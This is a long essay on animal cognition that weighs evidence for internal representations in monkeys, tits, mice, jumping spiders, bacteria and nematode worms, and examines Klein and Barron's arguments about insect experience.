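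A learned association between the two sounds might be enough to explain this result. Eagle alarms and eagle shrieks have often come close together in a monkey's life, so hearing one may lead it to expect the other, and it reacts less to a sound it expects. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the monkeys have a different kind of fear for each predator. Suzuki credits Darwin with the idea that different alarm calls express different types of fear. If the eagle alarm and the shriek both arouse eagle-fear, and that fear weakens with repetition, the monkeys would call less at the shriek without any internal representation of an eagle. The three conditions show that the monkeys sort sounds by predator, but not whether they do so using an internal representation, a link between sounds or a specific kind of fear.

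*Bioacoustic Field Research* describes how Zuberbühler later used the same two-step method with chimpanzee calls. Chimpanzees hunt Diana monkeys, which slip away silently when they notice chimpanzees. When the monkeys notice a leopard, they call loudly, which tends to make the leopard leave. Chimpanzees also scream when they meet a leopard. A monkey that takes the scream only as a sign of chimpanzees should keep quiet, while one that takes it as a sign of a leopard should call. The design is clever because the two interpretations predict opposite behaviour, so general alarm could not be mistaken for understanding. It is less effective at ruling out the association account, since a monkey that has often heard chimpanzees scream near leopards could have learned that link too.

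Varying the direction of the sounds and the length of the silence between them would better separate the accounts. Suppose a male gives the leopard alarm towards the east, and ten seconds later a leopard growls in the west, further away than any leopard could have run in that time. Monkeys that have registered a leopard in the east should take the growl to come from a second leopard and call again. After five minutes the first leopard could have walked round, so the same growl should surprise them less. If the monkeys had only associated the alarm with the growl, the association would be strongest after ten seconds and would not depend on direction, so they should call less after ten seconds than after five minutes.

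More recent work has not settled the matter. In 2025, *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* reported the first playback of alarm calls to that species. The call for predators in the air made the monkeys look up for longer than before, and the call for predators on the ground made them look down. The researchers acknowledge that the calls may indicate only where the danger is. Another 2025 study, *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, addresses fear more directly. It tested a single bonobo and found that alarm calls evoked representations of both an emotion and an object, whereas calls about food evoked neither. If this is right, an animal might well have both fear and a stand-in.

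### Japanese tits and a stick that moves like a snake

The Japanese tit, a small songbird, nests in tree holes, where its worst enemy is a rat snake that climbs up and eats the young. Tits give a harsh "jar" call only when they meet a snake, and a more general "chicka" call for crows, martens and other predators. *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* reports playing both calls to females sitting on eggs in nest boxes, which snakes can enter but crows and martens cannot. On hearing "jar" calls, the females left the box at once, and all of them then looked at the ground. On hearing "chicka" calls, most stayed in the box and looked out of the entrance.

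These responses suit snakes as well as the squirrel's hoarding suits winter, so they are open to the same doubt. In an experiment published in 2018, Suzuki looked for evidence of the intervening state. He attracted tits with recorded snake calls, then used a thin string to pull a short wooden stick up a tree trunk so that it moved like a snake. The tits approached the stick, but not when they heard general alarm calls or the calls that tits use to gather companions. They also ignored a stick that swung on a low shrub, even during snake calls. Suzuki concluded that the snake call had evoked a visual search image, a mental picture of a snake that the birds used to look for one.

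No snake was present, but the calls were still playing while the stick moved in plain view. Any representation of a snake would therefore be cued, in Gärdenfors's terms, and the experiment does not show how long it would last after the calls stopped.

Bond (2018), in *Searching images and the meaning of alarm calls*, admired the hypothesis but doubted the evidence. He offered an alternative account in which a tit can respond to a snake call without a mental picture of a snake. On this account, a tit that hears the call has an innate tendency to look down, which makes it more likely to notice something on the ground. A sinuous movement then releases the next innate response, which is to mob the snake (tits gather round a predator and harass it until it leaves).

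The controls weaken Bond's account but do not refute it. Suzuki also pulled the stick along the ground, and the tits approached it both there and on the trunk when they heard snake calls, but not when they heard general alarms. Tits scan horizontally when they hear general alarms, so if the calls had only changed where the birds looked, a stick on a trunk should have been easier for them to notice then. The control with a swinging stick rules out a general curiosity about moving objects. Kyoto University's *Visualizing danger from songbird warning calls* (2018) reports that the tits approached the stick but did not mob it, perhaps because they had noticed that it was not a snake. If its movement released mobbing, the tits should have mobbed it, although Bond could reply that a stick on a string is a weak releaser.

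Later work on coal tits makes an innate chain even less likely. Coal tits live alongside Japanese tits in the mountains and overhear their alarms. Suzuki found in 2020 that coal tits, too, approach the snake-like stick when they hear Japanese tits' snake calls, but not when they hear other calls or when the stick moves differently. He thinks they probably learn to connect the other species' call with snakes, though he says this needs confirming. If so, the link from call to snake need not be innate. It might still be an association, and the replication was done by the same researcher using the same method.

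The more serious rival explanation is a primed visual filter. The call might make the tit's visual system more sensitive to long, winding things, so that the bird notices a stick it would normally ignore. Such a filter explains why the tit approaches the snake-like stick but not the swinging one, and why other calls have no effect. The filter would be tuned to snakes without representing that a snake is present, just as a smoke alarm does not register a fire merely because its sensitivity has been turned up. If the tit instead represents that a snake is nearby, that representation is false whenever the call comes from a loudspeaker and no snake is there.

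Bond proposed a more thorough experiment using a jointed toy snake that could be painted like a rat snake. Researchers would first vary its colour, size, proportions, movement and position one at a time to see which matter. They would then test the same birds with the realistic snake alone, the realistic snake with a snake call, the wrong sort of model with a snake call, and a snake call alone. If the call evokes a search image, the birds should respond best to the realistic snake with the call, less well to the snake alone, worse again to the wrong model, and worst to the call alone. The call should also make them more likely to respond to a model that lacks some of the features of a snake.

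Suzuki, however, used a crude imitation of a snake because a realistic one would bring the birds over by itself, and nobody could then tell what the call had added. That is a good argument for the stick as a first step, but it does not answer Bond's point that one crude object reveals very little about what the birds are looking for. Even Bond's experiment would mainly establish how detailed the filter is, since each difference he predicts concerns how easily a bird finds and recognises a snake.

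A test of whether the tit takes a snake to be there would have to vary what the bird has already discovered. The experimenter could move the snake-like stick out of sight behind a trunk and also stop the calls, which the original stick experiment did not do. A filter should leave the bird alert to winding things anywhere in view, whereas a stand-in for a particular snake should direct its attention to the trunk. If the bird then hops round and finds the place empty, it should widen its search.

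### Mice that flee to a shelter that has gone

Where a mouse stops when it runs for cover can show what it has retained. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) put mice on a Barnes maze, a round platform with twenty identical holes at its edge, only one of which leads to a shelter. The mice had seven minutes to explore, and all found the shelter by themselves. Then a dark spot expanded overhead, like the shadow of a diving bird. Mice fear this innately. They started running about a fifth of a second later, in nearly straight lines to the shelter.

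To test whether a mouse simply runs away from what frightens it, the researchers sometimes projected the spot between the mouse and the shelter. The mouse ran *towards* the spot. Across 51 responses from 26 mice, the spot's position made no difference to where they went. Before running, a mouse turned its head towards the shelter, and in 91.5 per cent of trials it turned the shorter way round, which means that it had the direction before it began to turn. A loud ultrasonic sweep also sent mice to the shelter, but it made them run only 6 per cent of the time when they were already in a shelter, against 100 per cent outside.

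The researchers next tested whether something near the hole guided the mice. They built a platform whose outer ring could turn. Once a mouse was in the centre, they turned the ring by 36 to 90 degrees, along with the smells and visual markers near the shelter, and sounded the alarm. All eight mice ran to where the shelter had been. They stayed there for 4.6 seconds on average, two and a half times as long as mice usually spent at a hole they had reached by mistake. Mice also found the shelter accurately in complete darkness. When the researchers put a shelter in the middle of the platform and later removed it, frightened mice ran to the bare centre and stopped, although mice normally avoid open spaces.

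So the threat, the markers round the hole and the safety of the shelter neither steer the run nor end it. The remaining cue is the mouse's sense of its own movement. Vale and his colleagues think the mice rely mostly on path integration, keeping track of their position by adding up their own movements. The best alternative to the explanation that the mouse remembers the shelter as a place is therefore that it stores a direction and distance to run. A fixed direction, such as "run north", would not work because the mice set off from many different positions, so the mouse would have to update the stored direction with every step.

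Such a direction is an alternative to a *map*, but it still seems to be a representation. It corresponds to where the shelter lies relative to the mouse, and it guides the run even when the shelter is gone. It can also be wrong, as it was for the mice on the turned platform. Of Gładziejewski's conditions, only error detection is in doubt, and the experiments bear on that too.

In one experiment, the researchers let nine mice flee to the shelter once and then moved it to the opposite side of the platform. They waited until each mouse had visited the new shelter, which took between 4 and 82 seconds, and frightened it again. Four mice fled straight to the new place. The other five ran to the old one, but four of these then ran on at once, in a straight line, to the new shelter. All nine fled reliably to the new place after about four trials on average. The second runs suggest that these mice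 registered that the old place no longer offered shelter and turned to an alternative they had already stored. Even if reaching the closed hole simply frightened them again and set off a second response, they would have needed a second stored direction to follow.

These wasted first runs resemble a well-known mistake of human infants. A baby that has repeatedly found a toy at one spot often keeps reaching there after seeing someone hide it at another. Barton and Barrett report that a baby who fails this test can pass it with weights on its arms, or when it stands instead of sitting. They argue that a stable inner representation of the toy should not depend on the weight of an arm, and they would rather attribute the knowledge to the whole baby than to something in its brain. The mice suggest a more modest conclusion, because most of those that first ran to the wrong place showed a moment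 later that they already knew the right one. An animal's first move may reveal which of several retained states is controlling its behaviour, and the condition of its body may well affect which one does so without being part of what the animal has retained.

How a mouse responds to a threat also depends on what it has been able to learn about the shelter, and much less on whether there is a shelter. When the researchers closed the shelter hole and gave the mice seven minutes to discover this, the overhead spot no longer made them run, and they mostly froze instead. With a slowly expanding spot they froze in 95 per cent of trials, for about eight seconds on average and once for some 50 seconds. Five minutes after the hole was reopened, they fled to it as before. The mice on the turned platform also had no shelter where they were heading, but they ran because they had had no chance to find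 this out. This result is close to the test of the antelope that sees the leopard leave, and it is evidence against any account on which fright alone produces flight. It is compatible with the view that a place gains or loses a safety value through experience, but that view still requires the mouse to retain the place in memory.

The mice needed only one visit to learn where the shelter was. Some had spent just 18 seconds in it before the first alarm, and they ran there as accurately as the rest. Vale, Evans and Branco (2018) later described the procedure in detail in *A Behavioral Assay for Investigating the Role of Spatial Memory*. They stressed that it needs no training, which makes it easy for other laboratories to use.

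An experiment could test whether a mouse stores only a direction or a richer memory of its surroundings by moving it without its noticing, for instance on a slowly sliding floor, in an arena with clear landmarks on the distant walls. If the mouse relies only on a tally of its own movements, it should miss the shelter by the distance the floor has carried it, but if it remembers where the shelter lies among the landmarks, it should correct its course. Vale and colleagues acknowledge that landmarks beyond their control may have helped their mice in the light, so the question is still open.

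In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) gave mice a choice of paths, differing in length and shape, to a shelter. After about ten minutes of exploration, and at the first threat, the mice preferred paths that were short and that set off at a small angle from the shelter's direction. A stored direction could provide the angle but not the length of a path with bends in it, so the mice must have retained something about the paths as well. The researchers attribute the choice to an innate rule of thumb, which would explain why the mice did not have to learn by trying out escapes. To apply the rule, though, the mice still had to learn the lengths and angles by exploring.

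### Jumping spiders that walk away from their prey

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that eat other spiders. They have very sharp eyes and brains small enough to fit on a pinhead, and they often take long detours to reach their prey. In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) tested whether *Portia fimbriata* could choose the right detour when setting off meant losing sight of the prey.

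Each spider began on top of a cylinder 25 centimetres high. From there it could see two dishes and two routes made of bent aluminium rod. A dead spider, used as a lure, hung on a human hair above one of the dishes. Each route started with a vertical pole some way from the cylinder and led up, along and round to one of the dishes. The spider usually stood and turned about for a while, fixing its large front eyes on one thing after another, which the researchers called scanning. It then climbed down and walked across the base to one of the poles. Once it left the cylinder, it could not see the lure, the dish or the rod from which the lure hung, and the rim of the dish hid the lure until the spider was well along the route. The researchers scored the first pole it touched.

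They tested 624 laboratory-raised spiders, once each, in twelve arrangements. Many never touched a pole, especially around midday, when the species tends to be inactive. In every arrangement, most of the spiders that did choose a pole chose the one that led to the lure. This preference was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of arrangements. In the sixth, too few spiders chose a pole to allow a conclusion.

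The researchers varied the arrangement to test whether the spiders were following a simple rule. Hill had earlier suggested that jumping spiders make detours by heading for whatever object brings them closer to the prey. This rule would have failed in several arrangements, where the right pole stood on the far side of the cylinder from the lure and the spider had to walk directly away from the lure to reach it. Taking the first pole it came to would have failed in others, where the spider had to pass the wrong pole to reach the right one. Smell is unlikely to have guided the spiders, because the researchers soaked the dead spider in alcohol, sealed it with adhesive and wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests. Every spider was new to the task, so none could have learned the route by trial and error.

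The lure stayed in place throughout these earlier experiments, a gap that Cross and Jackson (2016) closed in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*. They tested 15 species with two boxes, one holding lures made from prey spiders and the other holding pieces of leaf. Water surrounded the apparatus, and these spiders avoid getting wet, so they had to use one of the two walkways. As soon as a spider started down from its tower, the researchers emptied both boxes. All 15 species still chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. According to Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence*, 251 spiders chose correctly and 15 did not, a success rate of 94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers hid during the trials because blinking attracts the spiders, as Cross told National Geographic (2016).

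Cross and Jackson took this as genuine cognition based on representation. The prey was no longer anywhere on the apparatus, but the walkways were still there, and the best rival explanation relies on them. While scanning from the tower, the spider could trace the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the pole where the walkway begins. It then needs only to head for that pole, because the walkway leads to the box without any further choices. On this account, the spider solves the problem while the prey is still visible and retains no information about the prey.

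Some researchers who study the spiders accept much of this. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes the spiders as holding an action plan in working memory, and notes that they seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. A plan to go to that pole is a retained state with content about what to do. It might count as a representation by Ward's condition, if it can get the spider to the pole by different movements. On the scanning account, though, the spider retains nothing about the prey. Critics who hold that the environment usually supplies whatever information an animal seems to lack could cite the pole as an example.

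A later study, *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019), shows that the choice depends on what the spider has seen at the end of the route. Cross and Jackson always provided a detour and sometimes added a causeway that led directly to the lures. *Portia africana* that had seen prey more often took the causeway if there was one and the detour if there was not. Those that had seen only leaves never took the detour. A general liking for walkways cannot explain these results, but here too a spider that scans before it leaves could choose its route while still on the tower.

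The behaviour of spiders that took the wrong route is harder to explain with the scanning account. Tarsitano and Jackson found that these spiders gave up much more often than those on the correct route, even on stretches where no spider could see the lure. Almost half of them turned back or jumped off at the top of the first pole. On the correct route, 35 per cent gave up before reaching the dish, but at a fairly even rate along the way. Something about the top of the wrong pole must therefore have looked wrong to the spider. Perhaps it had retained how the rods should run from there, or which direction the prey should be in. Tarsitano and Jackson say that nobody knows how the spiders did it.

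Other experiments give direct evidence that *Portia* retains something about its prey. In one that Cross and colleagues review, a *Portia africana* saw a lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid it for 90. When the shutter rose, the spider saw either the same lure or a different one. It was less likely to attack if the species or colour had changed, but not if the same lure faced another way, so it was not just comparing two images point by point. But the primed filter that might explain the Japanese tits' behaviour could also explain this result. The first lure might tune the spider's vision to one sort of prey, so that another sort triggers an attack less readily.

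A filter of that kind does not obviously explain how the spiders reacted when the *number* of prey changed. In these trials, a spider saw some lures from one tower, then walked a detour and climbed a second tower with opaque walls. While it climbed, the researchers either restored the original scene or replaced it with another. The spiders were less inclined to finish the detour if the number had changed between one and two, one and three, one and four, two and three, two and four, or two and six. Changing the size or layout of the lures made no difference if the number stayed the same, and neither did changing three lures to four or six. A visual system tuned to a certain kind of prey should respond at least as well to two of them as to one. Cross and colleagues propose that the spider holds a representation of the number in working memory, for up to 21 minutes in some trials, and compares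 it with what it sees.

Those trials show that *Portia* can retain something about prey during a detour, but not that it uses this to find the way. One test would be to open a shortcut only after the spider has climbed down from the tower, so that it has had no chance to scan the shortcut, and to leave the pole it had chosen in place. A spider that has retained only a plan to reach the pole should continue towards it, while one that has retained the position of the prey should take the shortcut. Since any new object might attract a spider, the shortcut should lead instead to the box where it saw the leaves in half of the trials.

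## Bacteria and nematode worms as reactive organisms

If stand-ins explain what the frightened mice and the jumping spiders did, some organisms presumably lack them. The usual candidates are the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Both find food by following chemicals and retain traces of what they sensed a little earlier. It is difficult to say why these traces should not count as stand-ins too.

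### How a bacterium follows a gradient

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and cannot steer. It swims roughly straight for a second or so, tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a largely random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food around it is rising, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually drifts up the gradient.

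Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1972) that bacteria detect a rise in the concentration of an attractive chemical by comparing concentrations over time, rather than between the two ends of the body. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more of the chemical. The new concentration was the same everywhere, yet for a while the bacteria hardly tumbled as they swam. A sudden drop in concentration made them tumble much more than usual.

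The comparison depends on two chemical processes that run at different speeds. In the faster one, receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY then drifts to the motors of the flagella, the filaments that drive the cell, and makes them reverse, so that the cell tumbles. An attractive chemical that binds to the receptors reduces CheA's activity. Within a fraction of a second, CheY carries less phosphate and the cell keeps swimming.

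A second enzyme steadily adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity again, and a third removes them, working faster when CheA is active. After a rise in concentration, methyl groups therefore build up until the cell tumbles at its usual rate again. Without this adjustment, a cell in rich broth would never tumble and could not find its way to anything richer. Because the adjustment takes time, the methylation level at any moment reflects the concentration a little earlier.

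In a simplified version, let s be the present effect of the attractant, m the opposing effect of the methyl groups, and a the amount by which CheA's activity exceeds its usual level. Then

a = m − s  and  dm/dt = (s − m)/τ

where τ is the time methylation takes to catch up. The second equation makes m a running average of past values of s, with the most recent counting most. The first says that tumbling depends on the recent past minus the present. If s rises by 0.1 every second and τ is 3 seconds, m stays 0.3 behind, and the cell tumbles less than usual for as long as the climb continues. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that *E. coli* in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it.

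### Whether the methyl groups stand in for anything

Read literally, Haugeland's definition largely fits the bacterium. The bacterium can no longer sense the concentration of three seconds ago, but its methyl groups retain the effect of that concentration and help to guide its swimming. Different amounts of methylation also correspond systematically to different concentrations.

A bacterium's record of past concentrations never guides the cell by itself, because tumbling depends only on the difference between past and present concentrations. When a bacterium swims out of a patch of food, it tumbles more often for a while and then returns to its usual rate. It does not head back, because it has not stored a direction. By contrast, the mice that found their old shelter closed and ran straight on to the new one had something that could direct a whole journey.

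It is also hard to say what a mistake would be. A mismatch between the methyl groups and the present concentration doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong, since the concentration really was different three seconds ago. Miłkowski's reason for excluding the Watt governor also applies here, because the loop responds to new input without evaluating its earlier output. Julius Adler showed in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* gathers even around chemicals it can hardly use as food. This might be an error in terms of the cell's survival, but nothing in the circuit registers it.

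The trace's four-second duration seems irrelevant to whether it is a representation. A trace that lasted for a week but was only ever used in a subtraction would be no better at directing behaviour towards something absent. The methyl groups are best regarded as part of the cell's bodily condition, which an organism can have and still be reactive. Calling them a representation of the recent past would mean accepting that a great many feedback devices have representations too.

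### Single cells that prepare for what comes next

Chemotaxis is suited to conditions in the near future only because chemical gradients tend to continue. Other work on *E. coli* is harder to reconcile with the idea that anticipation separates animals with representations from simpler organisms.

When a mammal swallows a bacterium, the bacterium first becomes warm and later, in the gut, runs short of oxygen. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) compared how the activity of *E. coli* genes changes in response to warmth and to low oxygen. The two responses were very similar, and warmed cells turned down genes for using oxygen even though it had not yet run out. The researchers then bred bacteria under conditions that broke the natural pairing of warmth with low oxygen, and the link soon weakened. Warming is therefore unlikely to force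 the cell's chemistry into a low-oxygen state, because breeding could hardly have undone a physical necessity so quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, studied how *E. coli* responds to lactose and maltose, which it usually meets in that order as it passes through the gut. Lactose switched on genes for digesting maltose, but maltose did not switch on the genes for lactose. The response therefore followed the order in which the sugars normally arrive, whereas a general response to sugar would have worked in both directions. Early exposure to lactose also helped the cells grow once they met maltose. Strains kept on lactose alone for many generations lost the response.

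Natural selection can build such a link without any cell learning that one thing follows another. Suppose a mutation makes warmth trigger preparations for low oxygen. Preparing lowers the cell's fitness by c each time it is warmed, and being prepared raises it by b if low oxygen follows, which happens with probability p. The mutation tends to spread when pb > c. With invented values of 5 for b and 1 for c, it spreads if low oxygen follows warmth more than one time in five. In a laboratory where low oxygen never follows warmth, mutants that have lost the link take over because they don't prepare needlessly. Cells inherit the link as a stretch of DNA that connects a present cue to a useful response.

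Tagkopoulos and his colleagues described this as a form of associative learning, and wrote that networks evolving in their computer simulations formed "internal representations" of the environment. Both descriptions fit the lineage better than the individual cell. One of Pavlov's dogs stops salivating if the bell rings often enough without food, but a bacterium with a fixed link prepares for low oxygen every time it is warmed, however often the oxygen stays plentiful. The link is corrected only over generations, as other bacteria leave more descendants. On a teleosemantic account, which derives content from evolved function, the cell's warmth signal might still mean that oxygen is about to fall, and be false in a well-aired flask. On Bickhard's account it could not, because the cell cannot detect the error.

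Either way, these bacteria show anticipatory behaviour in the ordinary sense of the term, and each needs only present warmth to produce it. Like the squirrel's hoarding, their behaviour is a strong reason not to define representation as whatever produces well-timed preparation.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped. *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* (Haley and Chalasani, 2024) describes two ways in which the worm follows a chemical to its source. In the first, which resembles the bacterium's method, the worm occasionally stops crawling forward, reverses and turns. This manoeuvre is called a pirouette, and the worm makes it more often when the concentration is falling. In the second, the worm steers by gradually bending its path towards the side where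 the chemical is more concentrated.

The neurons that detect these chemicals are effectively at a single point in the head, so the worm has to compare concentrations over time, as the bacterium does. It probably detects which side has the higher concentration through the side-to-side sweep of its head as it crawls. Some of its sensory neurons respond to a rise in concentration and others to a fall, and their signals converge on a small group of neurons that start and end reversals. An attractive odour, for instance, inhibits a pair of sensory neurons called AWC, which makes the worm less likely to reverse.

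The signal from the worm's sensory neurons mixes with other activity in the network before it reaches the neurons that drive a reversal. The sensory neurons therefore do not fix when the worm turns, and the same odour can have different effects on different occasions. This makes the worm's behaviour more than a simple reflex. MIT's *Navigating nematodes, scientists map out how brains implement behaviors* describes recordings from more than 100 neurons in worms moving towards or away from spots of odour, and reports that the worms "weren't just ambling randomly". However, the odour was present throughout, and a reactive organism can also respond to a present stimulus in an orderly way.

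A nematode's behaviour after its food has gone is more relevant. When moved from a patch of bacteria to a bare plate, the worm turns often and stays in a small area. It gradually turns less often, and after about 15 minutes it begins to search more widely. Rockefeller University's *Inside the brains of hungry worms, researchers find clues* reports that the local search lasts up to 20 minutes and that either smell or touch cues can trigger it. Searching nearby first makes sense where food comes in clumps, because a worm that has just lost some is probably near more.

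The worm's path could come from a representation of food nearby, which it gives up as the search fails, or simply from a fading tendency to turn. Such a tendency would keep the worm close to wherever it was without storing where the food was. Haley and Chalasani also report that the size of the last patch affects how widely the worm searches at first. The trace therefore holds more than the fact that food has gone, though a chemical whose level depended on recent feeding could store this extra information. A more telling experiment would be to remove a patch just after the worm had crawled off it and check whether its turns brought it back to that spot or only kept it near where it began to turn.

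Some worms hold a course for longer than chance would predict. Peliti, Chuang and Shaham (2013), in *Directional Locomotion of C. elegans in the Absence of External Stimuli*, tracked nearly 300 paths on bare plates 22 centimetres square. For each path they generated 100,000 artificial ones by shuffling its steps and turns, then compared how far the real and artificial paths got from their starting points. Nearly 30 per cent of the real paths got farther than at least 95 per cent of their artificial versions, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. An unnoticed cue on the plate is an unlikely explanation, because the worms showed no shared preference for any direction, and two worms placed one after the other on the same plate did not tend to go the same way.

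Each worm's heading at any moment was unrelated to its heading a minute or so earlier, yet its overall course could persist for tens of minutes. Peliti and colleagues suggest that no sensory cue drives this persistence. If they are right, something inside the worm maintains a direction without outside input. But there is no reason to think this internal state represents the direction of anything, and a state does not have to represent something just because it persists without input.

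### The remembered temperature

The worm's memory for temperature lasts much longer. Hedgecock and Russell (1975), in *Normal and mutant thermotaxis in the nematode*, found that worms raised with food at a certain temperature move towards that temperature when later put on a plate that is warmer at one end. Worms that have starved at a temperature lose their preference for it or avoid it. A few hours with food at a new temperature are enough to change which temperature they seek.

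Much of this memory is stored in a single pair of neurons called AFD. Kobayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Single-Cell Memory Regulates a Neural Circuit for Sensory Behavior*, removed AFD neurons from the worm and grew them in a dish, where a single neuron could still acquire, retain and reset a temperature memory. The memory works roughly as a threshold, the temperature at which the neuron begins to respond to warming. As in the bacterium, the cell compares the present stimulus with a slowly changing internal setting, but over hours rather than seconds.

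The case for representation is stronger in the worm than in the bacterium, but the worm would be representing what to do. Its stored temperature seems to meet Ward's condition for states that direct action, because a small change in it changes where on the plate the worm ends up, and the worm can get there by many different runs, bends and turns. The stored temperature might therefore have the content that the worm is to reach 20 degrees. This would not mean that the worm represents the food it once ate at 20 degrees. The food has changed how attractive that temperature is, much as a fright from a leopard might make an animal alarmed by the look of a bush without leaving any stand-in for the leopard.

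### Klein and Barron's contrast with insects

The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron made the nematode worm a standard example of a reactive animal, first in a longer paper and then in a summary of it, *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016). In the summary, they write that "all nematode behavior is a direct reaction to their immediate state". They grant that worms combine several senses, learn, and retain what they have learned, but they think worms lack any spatial sense. A worm cannot locate itself in its surroundings or detect where objects lie relative to one another, and it can connect two things only if it meets them together.

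Hungry rodents, ants and bees go to places where they have found food before, even if there is none there now. Klein and Barron conclude that "such anticipatory behavior is not possible for nematodes" because nematodes cannot form spatial relations between arbitrary objects. This is much more plausible if "such" limits the claim to travelling to a remembered place. A claim about all anticipation would be hard to reconcile with bacteria that prepare for low oxygen, or with worms that seek the temperature at which they used to eat.

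Their further claim that nematodes show no structured search is too strong. They cite the random dispersal of starving worms, but the move from local to wide search follows a definite pattern over time, and some of the later paths are straighter than a random search would produce. The University of Leeds' *Taste cells can control a whole animal's foraging* is closer to their view. It describes a worm that criss-crosses an area at random and moves on if it finds nothing, with its taste sensors directing the process.

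A maze experiment challenges the contrast more strongly. In *Caenorhabditis elegans learning in a structured maze environment*, Gourgou and colleagues (2021) let worms find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and found that the worms afterwards favoured that arm when the maze held no food. The worms had learned something that led them to where food had been, but it could have been just a tendency to turn one way at a junction, acquired by associating food with the sensation of turning. Worms entering a cross-shaped maze from the opposite end would reach the correct arm if they remembered the food's location, but the wrong one if they had only learned a turn. Klein and Barron would presumably predict that the worms would choose the wrong arm.

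### From a spatial model to experience

Klein and Barron mainly ask which animals have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. This question is separate from whether an animal has internal representations, but their answer depends on a claim about representation.

Klein and Barron start from the human brain. Following the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, they hold that damage to the cortex changes what a person is aware of, while the capacity to be aware at all depends on older structures beneath it, chiefly in the midbrain. These structures combine information about the surroundings, the body's movements and its current needs into a single model of the animal in space. The model also separates changes in the world from changes caused by the animal's own movement, as when a turn of the head makes the whole scene slide across the eye. Klein and Barron argue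 that this unified model gives an animal a perspective, and with it experience. Insect brains do the equivalent work with different parts, including a region that keeps track of the insect's heading, so they conclude that insects probably have the capacity for experience too, and that worms lack it because they have no such model.

They describe a modest model that the brain can construct from moment to moment and that need not run offline, although they still call the process representational "in a straightforward sense". An animal could therefore meet their definition even if everything it modelled was in front of it. A journey to an empty feeding place is evidence that an animal has such a model, but the definition does not require the modelled thing to be absent.

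Critics questioned the inference from the model to experience. In their reply, *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016) report that Shelley Adamo doubted that the functions they describe are sufficient for experience and wondered what a robot would gain from feeling pain. They answer that pain, like hunger, helps an animal weigh its needs against each other. That explains why a damage signal should affect decisions, but it is less clear that it explains why the signal should feel like anything. Klein and Barron admit to having little to add on that problem, though they are confident that science will eventually dissolve it.

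Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, argue that a brain experiences a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, and that this awareness requires a hierarchy of forward models, here mechanisms that predict the brain's internal sensory processing. A model of the animal in space does not meet this requirement. Klein and Barron replied to an earlier version of Brian Key's argument that a network observing the rest of the brain comes close to putting a second brain inside the first. They added that if Key only wants circuits that summarise sensory signals or feed back on them, insects already have those. Key and his co-authors want more than a summary, so this second reply probably doesn't apply to their version. The first objection is also weaker against a mechanism that merely predicts signals, because it can do so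 without understanding them, just as Gładziejewski's steering wheel can use a groove without understanding it.

Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, use reaCog, a network they helped to build, as a counterexample to Klein and Barron's standard for subjective experience. ReaCog controls a six-legged robot, contains a model of the robot's body, selects actions and can plan ahead. They argue that by this standard it ought to have subjective experience, but they see no ground for saying that it does. They also describe an experiment in which people learn to press a button for a single square but not for a pair of squares on either side of it. If the single square appears for about 30 milliseconds and the pair follows, people report seeing only the pair, yet they press the button. A function that sometimes comes with experience can evidently occur without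 it. Klein and Barron can accept this result, because they claim only that insects have the capacity for experience, not that any particular response involves it.

Cruse and Schilling agree that worms cannot navigate as ants and bees do, but they also deny that ants and bees need an integrated model to do so. Separate, fairly simple memories would be enough, one for the direction and distance of a food site and others for which way to move when a certain view appears. If so, an insect's trip to an empty feeding place is poor evidence for a unified model, but it is still good evidence for a stand-in, because the stored direction and distance guide the insect to something it cannot sense. The contrast with the worm may therefore hold for representation even if it does not hold for experience.

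Klein and Barron do not think any behavioural criterion will separate animals with experience from those without it unless researchers also study how the brain produces the behaviour. One of their examples comes from Barron's work with honeybees. The bees chose between two patterns and got a bitter drink if they chose wrongly. When the choice was hard, they more often took an exit that let them avoid choosing. They might have represented their own uncertainty, but they would do the same if bees simply leave when neither pattern attracts them more than the other.

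### The worm in the theory of 2025

In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) still exclude the worm, but no longer because of its supposedly direct reactions. They accept that *C. elegans* must in some sense integrate information, since food cues affect it less after a meal and its drives inhibit one another. They now object that these drives operate in parallel. An insect, they argue, converts its perceptions, needs and past rewards into a common framework and uses that to estimate the value of each possible action in several respects at once.

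Klein and Barron think that parallel drives amount to adding, and so cannot cope with choices where an animal needs some of each good. To use invented numbers, suppose one option offers 10 units of food and no safety, and another offers 4 of each. An animal that merely adds up the strengths of its drives scores the options 10 and 8 and takes the first, even if it needs both food and safety and so should take the second. No fixed rule for adding food to safety can reflect that either is worthless without the other.

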